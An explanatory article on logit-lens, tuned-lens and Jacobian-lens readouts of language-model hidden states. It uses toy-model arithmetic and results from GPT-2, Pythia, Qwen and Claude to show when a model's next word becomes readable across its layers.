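# Logit-lens readouts and when a language model's next word becomes readable

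## What a layer's state is and how a word is read from it

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It computes those probabilities through a series of layers, and a large model has dozens of them. After the last layer, a fixed conversion turns the model's internal numbers into a ranking of words. Researchers can apply the same conversion to the numbers after an earlier layer, such as the tenth or twentieth. They call this the logit lens, and it often gives a sensible ranking. The word that the model finally outputs tends to be near the top well before the last layer, and some kinds of words, including those like "the" and "of", get there much earlier than others.

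The meaning of a high rank at an early layer is less clear. The model may already have computed the word from the text, or the conversion may rank that word high for almost any text. In the second case, the rank is weak evidence about the model's computation. To tell these cases apart, we need to know fairly exactly what a layer holds and what the conversion does to it.

### Tokens, layers and states

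Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) first tried the logit lens on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, most of them English words. GPT-2's tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces, so "autoregressive" becomes "aut" followed by "oregressive".

The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries, and each of the 48 layers updates it but keeps its length the same. The vector at one layer and one text position is called a hidden state, so a ten-token text gives ten columns of hidden states, one above each token.

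Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes. Only the attention block moves information between positions in the text. In decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately.

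The column that starts from the token at position *i* ends as a prediction of the token at position *i* + 1. In "Today is a sunny", an example from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), the model predicts "day" at the top of the column above "sunny". According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the bottom of a column encodes little more than the identity of its own token. Any information about "Today" has to reach the column above "sunny" through attention.

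Even the bottom state supports a rough prediction. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with no layers, which looks up the vector for the current token and converts it directly into scores. Such a model can at most learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Full-size models still contain this direct path from the first vector to the output, in addition to what the layers contribute.

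### The running sum

Layers add to the state. They do not replace it. If h(l) is the state after layer l, and F is whatever the next layer computes, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Each layer has its own F, which covers attention and feed-forward. Because of attention, F also depends on the states at earlier positions, though the notation doesn't show this. The running sum, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, equals the first vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, since they add something close to the negative of what they take in.

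The equation holds for "pre-LayerNorm" models, which normalise the input to each block but not the stream itself. Most current models use this design. Older designs normalised the stream after each addition, so the stream was no longer a plain sum. For that reason, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) restricts its account of early reading mainly to pre-LayerNorm models.

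### From a state to a ranking

After the last layer, the model normalises the state again. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and other models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

The model then applies the unembedding matrix, which holds one output vector per vocabulary token. For each token, it multiplies the normalised state and the output vector entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is the token's logit. A token's logit is high when its output vector is long and points in much the same direction as the state.

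The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Sorting the tokens by logit gives their ranks, and softmax preserves that order. The division in RMSNorm also preserves the order because it scales every logit by the same positive factor, though this scaling affects how confident a prediction looks.

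A toy model with a vocabulary of three words, states of two numbers each and no normalisation shows the arithmetic. Its output vectors are (2, 0) for "the", (0.5, 1.5) for "day" and (0.5, 0.5) for "dog". In sentence A, "Today is a sunny", the column above "sunny" passes through the states (1, 0.2), (1, 0.8) and (0.6, 1.6). The logit of "day" after the first layer is 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.8. The other logits are calculated in the same way.

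| After layer | State | Logit of "the" | Logit of "day" | Logit of "dog" | Rank of "day" | Probability of "day" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 19% |
| 2 | (1, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2 | 36% |
| 3 (final) | (0.6, 1.6) | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1 | 70% |

By rank alone, nothing happens between the first layer and the second: "day" is second both times. Yet its probability nearly doubles. Ranks discard a good deal, and many researchers therefore also compare whole predictions, usually with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a final prediction p and an early prediction q it is

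KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log₂( p(v) / q(v) )

With base-2 logarithms, the KL divergence is measured in bits. It is the average number of extra bits per token needed to store tokens drawn from p using a code optimized for q instead of one optimized for p. It is zero when the two predictions are identical. In sentence A it falls from 0.95 bits after the first layer to 0.40 after the second and 0 at the end, so it shows progress that isn't visible in the rank.

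KL divergence is only loosely a distance, because its value depends on which prediction comes first. In the first row of the toy model, swapping the two changes the divergence from 0.95 to 0.99. It also doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. nostalgebraist plotted the divergence of each GPT-2 layer from the final output and described the prediction as jumping away from the input and then gliding towards the output. After a reader objected, nostalgebraist called that picture misleading, since the plotted numbers do not measure steps along a path through any space.

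### Reading early leaves the later updates out

Apply the residual equation again and again, starting from some layer l, and the final logits become a function of the state at that layer plus everything added afterwards. With L layers, and W for the unembedding matrix:

final logits = W · Norm[ h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L−1)) ]

Belrose and colleagues use this form to say exactly what early reading does. It sets every F term to zero and keeps the rest:

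early logits = W · Norm[ h(l) ]

In the toy model, the second layer adds (0, 0.6) and the third adds (−0.4, 0.8). Dot products distribute over sums, so each word's final logit splits into one part per term. "Day" gets 0.8 from the first state, 0.9 from the second layer's update and 1.0 from the third's, for a total of 2.7. "The" gets 2.0, 0 and −0.8, for a total of 1.2. A reading after the first layer includes only the 0.8 and the 2.0, so "the" ranks first. It stays ahead until the third layer, which raises the logit for "day" and lowers the one for "the".

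In a real model, the final normalisation complicates this split because the divisor depends on the finished sum. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) treats RMSNorm as a scaling that all the terms share, so the final logits still divide into one contribution per layer, as in the toy model. A reading at layer l normalises the unfinished sum, so its scale will generally differ from the final one.

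A more serious complication is that the omitted terms depend on the state h(l) itself. The state contributes its own term to the sum, but it is also an input to every later layer and helps determine what those layers add. Early reading includes only the direct contribution. Suppose the toy states had a third number, and every output vector had a zero in that place. The third number would never change a logit directly, but a later layer could still use it as input and add (−0.4, 0.8) to the first two numbers because of it.

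### Three claims about an early word

After the second layer "day" ranks second. That sentence makes one claim, and it is easy to hear two more in it.

Whether a word can be read from a state is a matter of arithmetic and depends on both the state and the output vectors. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) show how much the output vectors matter. They ran an early snapshot of Pythia-1B, an open model with public snapshots from throughout its training, on "The keys to the cabinet". With that snapshot's own unembedding matrix, the final state gave "is" a higher score than the correct "are", but with the matrix from the end of training, the same state gave "are" the higher score.

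A high rank does not establish the second claim, that the state carries information about this particular text. Gupta and colleagues point out that in the early layers attention has gathered little of the context, and that the facts stored in a model's weights sit mostly in its middle layers. Without seeing the text, the best guess for the next token is a very common one, since the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of English Wikipedia. The lead that "the" holds in the first two toy states could be a guess of this kind, and so could the second place of "day". One sentence is not enough to tell; that would require running a different text to see whether "day" drops.

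A layer's state can contain information about the text even when the right word is not ranked first. Researchers look for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recover some fact from hidden states. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer's state recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials in which the model had answered wrongly. The logits may still contain the answer in such cases, so this result doesn't show that the unembedding matrix discarded it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that always ranks the same option first, while the score of its second option reveals the right answer exactly. A probe on the state beats the model's top choice on every error, but the full list of logits holds just as much information as the state, so the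 fair comparison is between the state and all the logits.

The third claim is that later layers use the information that can be read from a state. Readouts and probes cannot establish this because they only measure the state. Testing it requires changing the state and observing how the output changes. One way to do this is activation patching, which replaces a state in one run with the state from another.

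Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran interventions of this sort on models that complete strings of nested brackets. The models are far smaller than GPT-2, with two layers and one attention head in each. To close a bracket correctly, a model needs the type of the most recent one still open. Probes could also recover the nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but deleting the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy. The models may still use the depth information, since further interventions suggested that it influences where attention goes. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. *Causality ≠ Decodability,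 and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer states, although patching those states flipped the answer.

Suppose we delete the second layer's update, (0, 0.6), from the toy model and the third layer still adds (−0.4, 0.8). The final state is then (0.6, 1.0), the logits are 1.2 for "the", 1.8 for "day" and 0.8 for "dog", and "day" still ranks first. In that case, the gain for "day" in the second layer was real and readable, but the model would have predicted "day" without it. However, the third layer may have added (−0.4, 0.8) only because the second number had already reached 0.8, and then "day" might no longer rank first after the deletion. The numbers in the table are consistent with both possibilities. To find out which is true, someone would have to change the state after the second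 layer and run the third layer again.

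## Reading the middle layers with the model's own output matrix

The logit lens sends every unfinished sum through the last steps of the model as if the sum were finished. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on a text and store the state h(l) after every layer l, at every text position.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to each stored state, including its learned factors and any learned offset.
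3. Multiply each normalised state by the unembedding matrix, which gives one logit per token.
4. Sort the tokens by logit, and apply softmax to get probabilities as well.

The lens needs no training and leaves the model unchanged. After the last layer it returns exactly the model's own output.

Some definitions omit the second step. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the early logits as W · h(l), the unembedding matrix times the raw state. Skipping the division doesn't change the ranks, but skipping the learned factors can. Suppose the toy model had an RMSNorm with learned factors of 0.5 and 1.5. Up to a common scale, the state after the second layer would change from (1, 0.8) to (0.5, 1.2). The logit of "the" would fall from 2.0 to 1.0 and that of "day" would rise from 1.7 to 2.05, so "day" would rank first.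 A reading that skipped the factors would wrongly rank "the" first.

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist used an intermediate version, which centred and scaled the states but left out the learned factors and offset. The post's readings may therefore differ somewhat from those of the current procedure. A commenter under the post pointed to a paper on BERT, an older language model, that had introduced essentially the same idea a few months earlier.

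### What the readings look like in GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top-ranked token for each layer and position in a grid. Many columns followed a similar course. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Then came shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and after those, better guesses that approached the final one. Some columns skipped a stage.

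The wrong guesses were often sensible. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers ranked "enormous" or "massive" first. After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", before the model reached the correct "oregressive".

In the column above "175" in "model with 175", the top token in the middle layers was "million". The model's final prediction was a comma, as in 175,000, but the actual text continues with "billion", so both predictions were wrong. The grid compares each layer with the model's final prediction, so the comma counts as correct. A study that scored each layer against the actual text would count the whole column as a failure.

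For each layer, nostalgebraist also plotted where the model's final choice ranked among all 50,257 tokens. In most columns, its rank improved sharply by the middle layers, where it was often among the leading candidates even if it wasn't yet first.

These observations come from a handful of passages inspected by eye. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports how often the lens's top-ranked token in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small was the word that actually came next, across 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text.

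| Layers completed | Top token is the actual next token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.9% |
| 6 | 8.6% |
| 8 | 17.0% |
| 10 | 29.5% |
| 12 (final) | 39.0% |

Halfway through, the lens has less than a quarter of its final accuracy, and most of the gain comes after the seventh layer. This is consistent with the 2020 plots, because a word can be in the top ten or top hundred for several layers before it reaches first place, and the two models differ in size by a factor of about twelve. But at least for the small model, "a pretty good guess by the middle" does not mean that the right word is usually in first place by then.

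### Where the input token goes

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up the vectors of incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones. Before the first layer, the lens therefore compares the input token's vector with itself, and that token ranks first with a probability close to one. In the no-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, the first vector predicts a likely next token. With a shared matrix, and ignoring normalisation and position, "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", because both scores are the dot product of the same two vectors. The direct path from input to output therefore can't represent which of the two comes first.

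After a single layer, the input token has almost always disappeared from the top of the ranking. nostalgebraist had expected the layers to shift gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output, and first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input at once. An addendum qualified that conclusion with plots of the input token's rank, which fell quickly but often stayed in the hundreds or thousands, still high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. How far it fell also depended on context, since the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed in quite different ways.

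In the "plasma" example, the text first said that when people say "plasma", they sometimes mean a state of matter. The next sentence, about other times, repeated "when people say", and GPT-2 correctly continued with "plasma". The model only had to copy a word from the previous sentence, yet "plasma" ranked poorly at the final position until the last few layers. At the first "plasma", the token's own rank stayed strikingly high through the layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT", which were also new to their passage, were preserved less well.

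The readings can't establish the post's claim that the word is retrieved only at the end. They show that the state at the last position did not point towards the output vector of "plasma" until late. An earlier layer may already have retrieved the word and stored it in another direction, in which case the last layers only converted it to the output direction. A repeated token can also appear earlier. Barez and colleagues give the example of a 12-layer model given A B C A B, where the token C may enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rank first by the end. They add that when the repetition is part of a complex linguistic pattern, the probabilities may stay flat until the last few layers.

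### Why the method works at all

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states that the logit lens assumes the model already stores a concept at layer l along the direction the concept will have at the output. This means all layers would use the same basis, or assignment of directions to meanings. The assumption may not hold, because a direction may have a different meaning in the middle layers than at the output.

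nostalgebraist gave two reasons to expect this of GPT-2. One is the residual connection: because layers only add to the state, a change of basis takes extra work. The other is weight decay, a penalty during training on the sum of the squared weights. Squaring makes one large change dearer than many small ones. A change of size 1 in a single layer costs 1² = 1, whereas ten layers that each contribute 0.1 cost 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 in total. Training therefore favours models that approach their output in small steps, and the intermediate states of such a model will tend to resemble the final one.

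Belrose and colleagues later found some support for the stepwise part. In Pythia-6.9B, they compared each layer's update with the direction that would reduce the prediction error fastest. At every layer, the update leaned towards that direction at least 95% of the time, but the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05, where 1 means the same direction. That is far more than random vectors would show in a space of this size, though most of each update lies in other directions.

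The post also gives a counterexample, a network that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its states at every layer. The rotations lose no information and leave the output unchanged, but the lens fails because the intermediate states are no longer aligned with the output matrix.

Suppose the toy model's second layer also rotates the state by a quarter-turn, so that (1, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 1), and the third layer rotates it back before adding its usual update. The final state is still (0.6, 1.6), and "day" is still the top word with the same probability. But after the second layer, the lens now gives "the" −1.6, "day" 1.1 and "dog" 0.1, so "day" becomes the top word one layer earlier than before. A quarter-turn the other way would have put "day" last. The layer at which a word becomes readable therefore depends on how the model stores its intermediate results as well as on what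 it computes.

With the rotation, the squared lengths of the second and third updates add up to 6.20, compared with 1.16 without it. Larger updates generally require larger weights, so weight decay makes such a network unlikely but not impossible. The argument doesn't establish how closely the bases of a real model's layers must agree.

### Models that resist the method

For some models they agree poorly. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from EleutherAI, and could extract little of use. The proposed repair was to keep the model's last layer and skip only the layers between it and the state being read:

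early logits = W · Norm[ h(l) + F_last(h(l)) ]

This variant may help if the last layer does much of the conversion into the output basis, but the reading then also reflects what that layer adds. In the toy model, applying the variant after the first layer amounts to deleting the second layer's update. If the third layer's update stays the same, "day" then ranks first, whereas the plain lens ranks "the" first at that point. The third layer moved "day" to the top, using an input that it never receives in normal operation.

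The repair only partly worked. Belrose and colleagues applied it to GPT-Neo-2.7B, using the abstract of a well-known machine-learning paper as input, and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They also found that the plain lens works poorly on BLOOM, another open model, and on OPT-125M, a small model from Meta.

The logit lens fails on BLOOM and OPT-125M by often ranking the input token first in more than half the layers, whereas in GPT-2 that token is no longer visible in the readout after one layer. This can produce false positives when the model's final prediction repeats the current word, as in "very very". The lens would rank that word first from the beginning, and a measurement of early readability would wrongly count it as an early prediction.

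A readout can also look reasonable at individual positions and still be skewed overall. To measure this skew, Belrose and colleagues averaged each vocabulary token's probability in the early predictions over a large body of text. They did the same for the final layer and took the KL divergence between the two average distributions. An unbiased readout would score zero even if it were often wrong at individual positions, because its errors would balance out.

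For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the repair of keeping the last layer in the readout. A divergence of 4 bits means that the early shares of the tokens the model goes on to predict are too small by a factor of 16 on average (a geometric average, weighted by the final shares), and 5 bits means a factor of 32. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits.

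Belrose and colleagues argue that such a bias rules out reading the sequence of early predictions as a belief that the model revises as evidence comes in, because a rational belief should not move in a direction that an observer can foresee. With a biased lens, someone who knew which tokens a layer underrates could bet on them and expect to profit. A token that the lens overrates will also tend to reach any given rank early, whatever the text.

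One cause of these failures is that the distribution of the states changes with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the states, or how their entries vary together, across the layers of Pythia-12B and found that it differed more between layers that were further apart. Two entries with extremely high variance, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison, but the drift remained after they were removed. Across models, the covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, from which the lens takes its normalisation and output matrix.

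### Recent models

Researchers still use the plain lens routinely and get similar results with newer models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the lens is highly informative for the final third of a network but often produces gibberish in the early layers, where the states may hold positional information in directions that the output matrix does not decode. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes examples from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, also reports that the lens gives uninterpretable readouts in earlier layers.

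The final word becomes readable much later in some models than in others. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how often the lens's top three tokens included the model's final choice in two models that take spoken input. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share reached 40% in the middle layers and climbed steadily towards 100% from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19 and then rose sharply at layer 21. We can't tell from the lens alone whether Kimi-Audio computes its choice later or only converts it into the output basis later.

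The lens also picks up words that the model isn't about to output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a teaching tool for people without a technical background, shows this with a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. When applied to the state above "Tower" after layer 20, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, though neither is a natural next word there. In an earlier workshop, a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the list "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The lens ranked "steward" highly at several intermediate layers, but the model then output "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

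Larger samples suggest that such findings aren't all lucky examples. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) looked at questions that Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had failed to answer. The correct answer was readable through the plain lens in 26.8% to 33.4% of these failures, compared with 11.5% to 13.5% for a control with shuffled labels. With a trained readout, it was readable in 33.6% to 40.7%.

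The lens did much worse in a test in *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), which asked models for facts that depend on an unstated step, such as the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. The model has to get from the church to Spain to Madrid, and nobody mentions Spain. Scripted participants then unanimously gave a wrong answer, and some of the models adopted it. Ni and Zou measured how often the unstated word was still among the top 100 tokens in preselected layers, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated control word. When the models had adopted the wrong answer, the plain lens scored 0.06 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.00 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.05 for Gemma-4-E4B. The Jacobian lens, which corrects for changes between layers, scored 0.85, 0.22 and 0.24.

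Those numbers slightly overstate the Jacobian lens's advantage. For Qwen3.6-27B, Ni and Zou chose the layers partly because the Jacobian lens beat the plain one there on separate development data. Their choice of layers for Gemma did not depend on the plain lens, so that comparison is fairer, and its results are mixed. When Gemma had kept its original answer, the two lenses were nearly level, at 0.54 and 0.61. The results also depend on the cut-off at rank 100. When ranks were compared without a cut-off, the plain lens also placed the unstated word above the control, and in Gemma it did so by slightly more than the Jacobian lens. The plain readout therefore still contained information about the word, even when the word ranked too low to count.

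The plain lens is good enough for some purposes, and sometimes better than a trained readout. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used it to follow two opposing answer tokens through the layers on yes-or-no questions, and an exploratory check on 100 prompts gave no sign that using a trained readout instead would change the results much. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used lenses to choose the layer at which adding a vector to the state would most increase the probability of a desired answer. On Gemma-2-2B, the plain lens identified the best layer or came close in four of five families of tasks, while a trained readout did so only for geography. On analogies, the plain lens identified the best layer, while the trained readout indicated one three layers earlier, where the intervention had 8% of the best layer's effect. This kind of steering works through the state's direct contribution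 to the output, which the plain lens measures.

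## Correcting the readout for each layer

Using the plain lens means treating everything that later layers would add as zero and assuming that a direction means the same in the middle of the model as at the output. Two newer readouts are meant to correct for these simplifications by changing the state before it goes through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. In the tuned lens, the change is fitted to examples of the model's output, while in the Jacobian lens it is calculated from the model's derivatives. The two readouts can rank quite different words first at the same layer.

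### Drift and outliers

Belrose and colleagues use "representational drift" to mean a model's tendency to store the same feature differently at different layers. The shift in covariance they measured across the layers of Pythia-12B is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it, because later layers also hold different information, and that alone would change the covariance.

A related problem is that many models have outlier dimensions, a few entries of the state that vary far more than the rest and are spread unevenly over the layers. Suppose a state has 1,600 entries, one of which is 200 while the others are about 1 in size. RMSNorm divides by about 5, so the ordinary entries shrink to 0.2 and the outlier is still near 40. Unless the learned factor for that entry is small, the plain lens will give higher scores to tokens whose output vectors have a large value in that entry. That early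 ranking is misleading if a later layer would have cancelled the outlier. Belrose and colleagues note that removing such a direction can drastically harm a model's performance, so deleting the outliers is not a safe remedy.

The plain lens can also fail without drift. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the model can come to rely on that vector. The plain lens leaves it out, so the output matrix receives an input unlike those it normally gets.

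### The tuned lens

The first part of the correction deals with these typical updates. It replaces the missing updates with a constant vector b(l), one for each layer:

early logits = W · Norm[ h(l) + b(l) ]

In the toy model, the third layer adds (−0.4, 0.8) in sentence A. In a second sentence, B, the model's final prediction is "the". The state after the second layer in B is (1, 0.1), and the third layer adds (0.2, 0.2). The average of the two updates is (−0.1, 0.5), a reasonable choice for b. Adding b to sentence A's state after the second layer gives (0.9, 1.3), so "day" scores 2.4 and "the" scores 1.8. "Day" now ranks first one layer earlier than under the plain lens. In sentence B, adding b gives (0.9, 0.6), and "the" correctly stays ahead.

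The same constant raises "day" by 0.7 and lowers "the" by 0.2 in every sentence. It made "day" readable earlier in sentence A without adding any information about that sentence.

The second part deals with drift. Belrose and colleagues multiply the state by a learned matrix A(l), which translates from the layer's directions into those of the output:

tuned-lens logits = W · Norm[ A(l) · h(l) + b(l) ]

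In the toy network that rotated its states by a quarter-turn, the correct A rotates them a quarter-turn back. It changes (−0.8, 1) into (1, 0.8), so the lens gives the same reading as in the unrotated network.

To train A and b, Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and run it on ordinary text. At every position they compute the KL divergence KL(p ‖ q), where p is the model's final prediction and q is the lens's prediction from layer l. They then adjust A and b to reduce the average divergence. If the target were instead the word that actually follows in the text, the lens could learn facts about language that the model hasn't learned, and its readings would then overstate what the model had computed.

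Each A starts as the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the plain lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million in total. The output matrix stays fixed, which keeps the learned part small. For the largest GPT-2, each A would have 2.6 million entries (1,600 × 1,600), while each new output matrix would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training new output matrices also took much longer and often gave worse predictions.

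"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measured prediction quality by perplexity, which is low when a readout gives the actual next token a high probability. A readout that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. The tuned lens had a much lower perplexity than the plain lens across the model families the paper tested, which included models of up to 20 billion parameters. On BLOOM-560M, this held whether or not the readout also kept the model's last layer. The tuned lens also had a much smaller bias than the plain lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

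A lens trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss. Belrose and colleagues tried every pairing of lens and layer in Pythia-12B and found that the loss was smaller between layers with similar covariance (rank correlation −0.78). This is better evidence of drift than the covariance alone, because it shows that the same translation gradually stops working. The loss was higher when they applied a lens trained on a layer with the two outlier entries to a layer without them than when they did the reverse.

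The lens also still works after the model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues applied the matrices and offsets they had trained for LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from it, using Vicuna's own output matrix. On general text, the borrowed lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final predictions than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations, the difference was not significant.

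### How much earlier words become readable

Balogh also ran the tuned lens on GPT-2 Small in the Wikipedia test, which counts how often the top-ranked token is the actual next token.

| Layers completed | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 12 (final) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

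After one layer, the tuned lens is right three times as often as the plain lens. The gap in accuracy peaks at 8.2 percentage points after seven layers and disappears at the end, where both readouts match the model's output. But under both lenses, accuracy rises slowly over the first five layers and much faster from the sixth to the tenth. A mismatch of directions that a linear map could correct therefore can't explain most of the late rise.

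Balogh also recorded the layer at which the correct token first ranked highest under the tuned lens. The correct token ranked highest at some layer in 47% of cases, but at the output in only 39%. So in about 8% of cases, it ranked highest at an earlier layer but not at the output.

The improvement after the first layer may have little to do with the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues split a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 into its matrix A and its added vector b. In roughly the first third of the model, A was close to the identity, and when they removed b, the tuned lens and the plain lens gave nearly identical predictions. They conclude that the tuned lens's early advantage does not depend on the input. Its predictions still depend on the model's state, but the gain over the plain lens comes from b, which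 is the same for every text and may amount to a preference for frequent words.

Balogh's accuracy figures don't separate the two parts, so we don't know whether the rise from 3.0% to 9.0% in GPT-2 has the same cause. One hint is that the tuned lens is already right 3.5% of the time before the first layer, five times as often as the plain lens, even though both readouts can depend only on the current token at that point.

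### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens comes from the same work by Gurnee and colleagues. It is based instead on how a small change to the state at layer l would change the final state.

Suppose only one layer remains. The final state is h + F(h). If we add a small vector δ to h, the final state changes by δ itself, which the running sum carries along, plus the change in what the layer adds. For a small δ, that second change is approximately F′ · δ, where F′ is the matrix of the layer's derivatives. Together they make

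change in final state ≈ (I + F′) · δ

where I is the identity matrix. When several layers remain, the change passes through each of them in turn, so we multiply their matrices. The product is called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final state changes with entry j of the early one. If we ignored all the F′ terms, only the identity would remain, and we'd be back at the plain lens.

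Attention complicates this, because a change at position t can also affect the final states at later positions t′. There is a separate Jacobian for every such pair, and different texts have different Jacobians too. Gurnee and colleagues average them all into one matrix per layer:

J(l) = average over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

They then read the state through this matrix:

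Jacobian-lens logits = W · Norm[ J(l) · h(l) ]

The calculation can also run backwards, from a token to a direction at layer l. That direction is the transpose of J multiplied by u, where u is the token's output vector with the fixed factors of the final normalisation multiplied in. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes it as the direction of steepest first-order steering. Among small pushes of equal length, a push in this direction most increases the token's average score, measured before the normalisation divides by the state's size.

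Averaging the Jacobian over a thousand unrelated texts dilutes effects that depend on how a particular prompt uses a concept, while preserving the concept's more general effect. Suppose part of a state stands for France. Strengthening that part may raise the score of "Paris" in a question about capitals, or of "French" in a question about languages. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix such effects with the general one, which is that a state containing France makes the model more likely to write "France".

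Averaging over later positions lets the lens pick up words that the model may need further on. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains this with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the position of Jordan's surname, the model retrieves facts about him, including "basketball", before the sentence mentions a sport. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word there, so a readout that considered only the next token would be unlikely to show it.

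Later positions dominate the average. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs in which t′ is at or after t, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them. The reviewer notes that in the paper's quantitative tests, single-position variants only mildly outperformed the plain lens, so most of the measured advantage comes from including later tokens. But Gurnee and colleagues told the reviewer that the single-position version still gave better readings than the plain lens in earlier layers when judged by eye.

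For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's training data, and measured the effect on the second-to-last layer. Including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings. The method needs no labels or trained predictor, and with only ten sequences it beat the other two lenses in the researchers' tests. However, it needs one backward pass, which computes derivatives, for every entry of the state vector.

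### From noise to concepts to the next word

Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100 by depth. Up to about layer 38, the Jacobian lens mostly gives noise. From there to about layer 92, the top words are often neither in the input nor about to be output. In the last few layers, the lens switches to showing the next token.

In one test, researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the model's state at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first over a range of layers, although the model never wrote it. In the last layers, the top token became "edly", which completes the word. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", before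 it switched to the next token.

Across ordinary text, the word the model chooses is almost never among the lens's top words in the first third of the layers. It appears among them slowly more often through the middle layers, and the rate rises steeply near the end. Under this readout, most final words become readable late, even though the lens produces many interpretable words in the middle layers.

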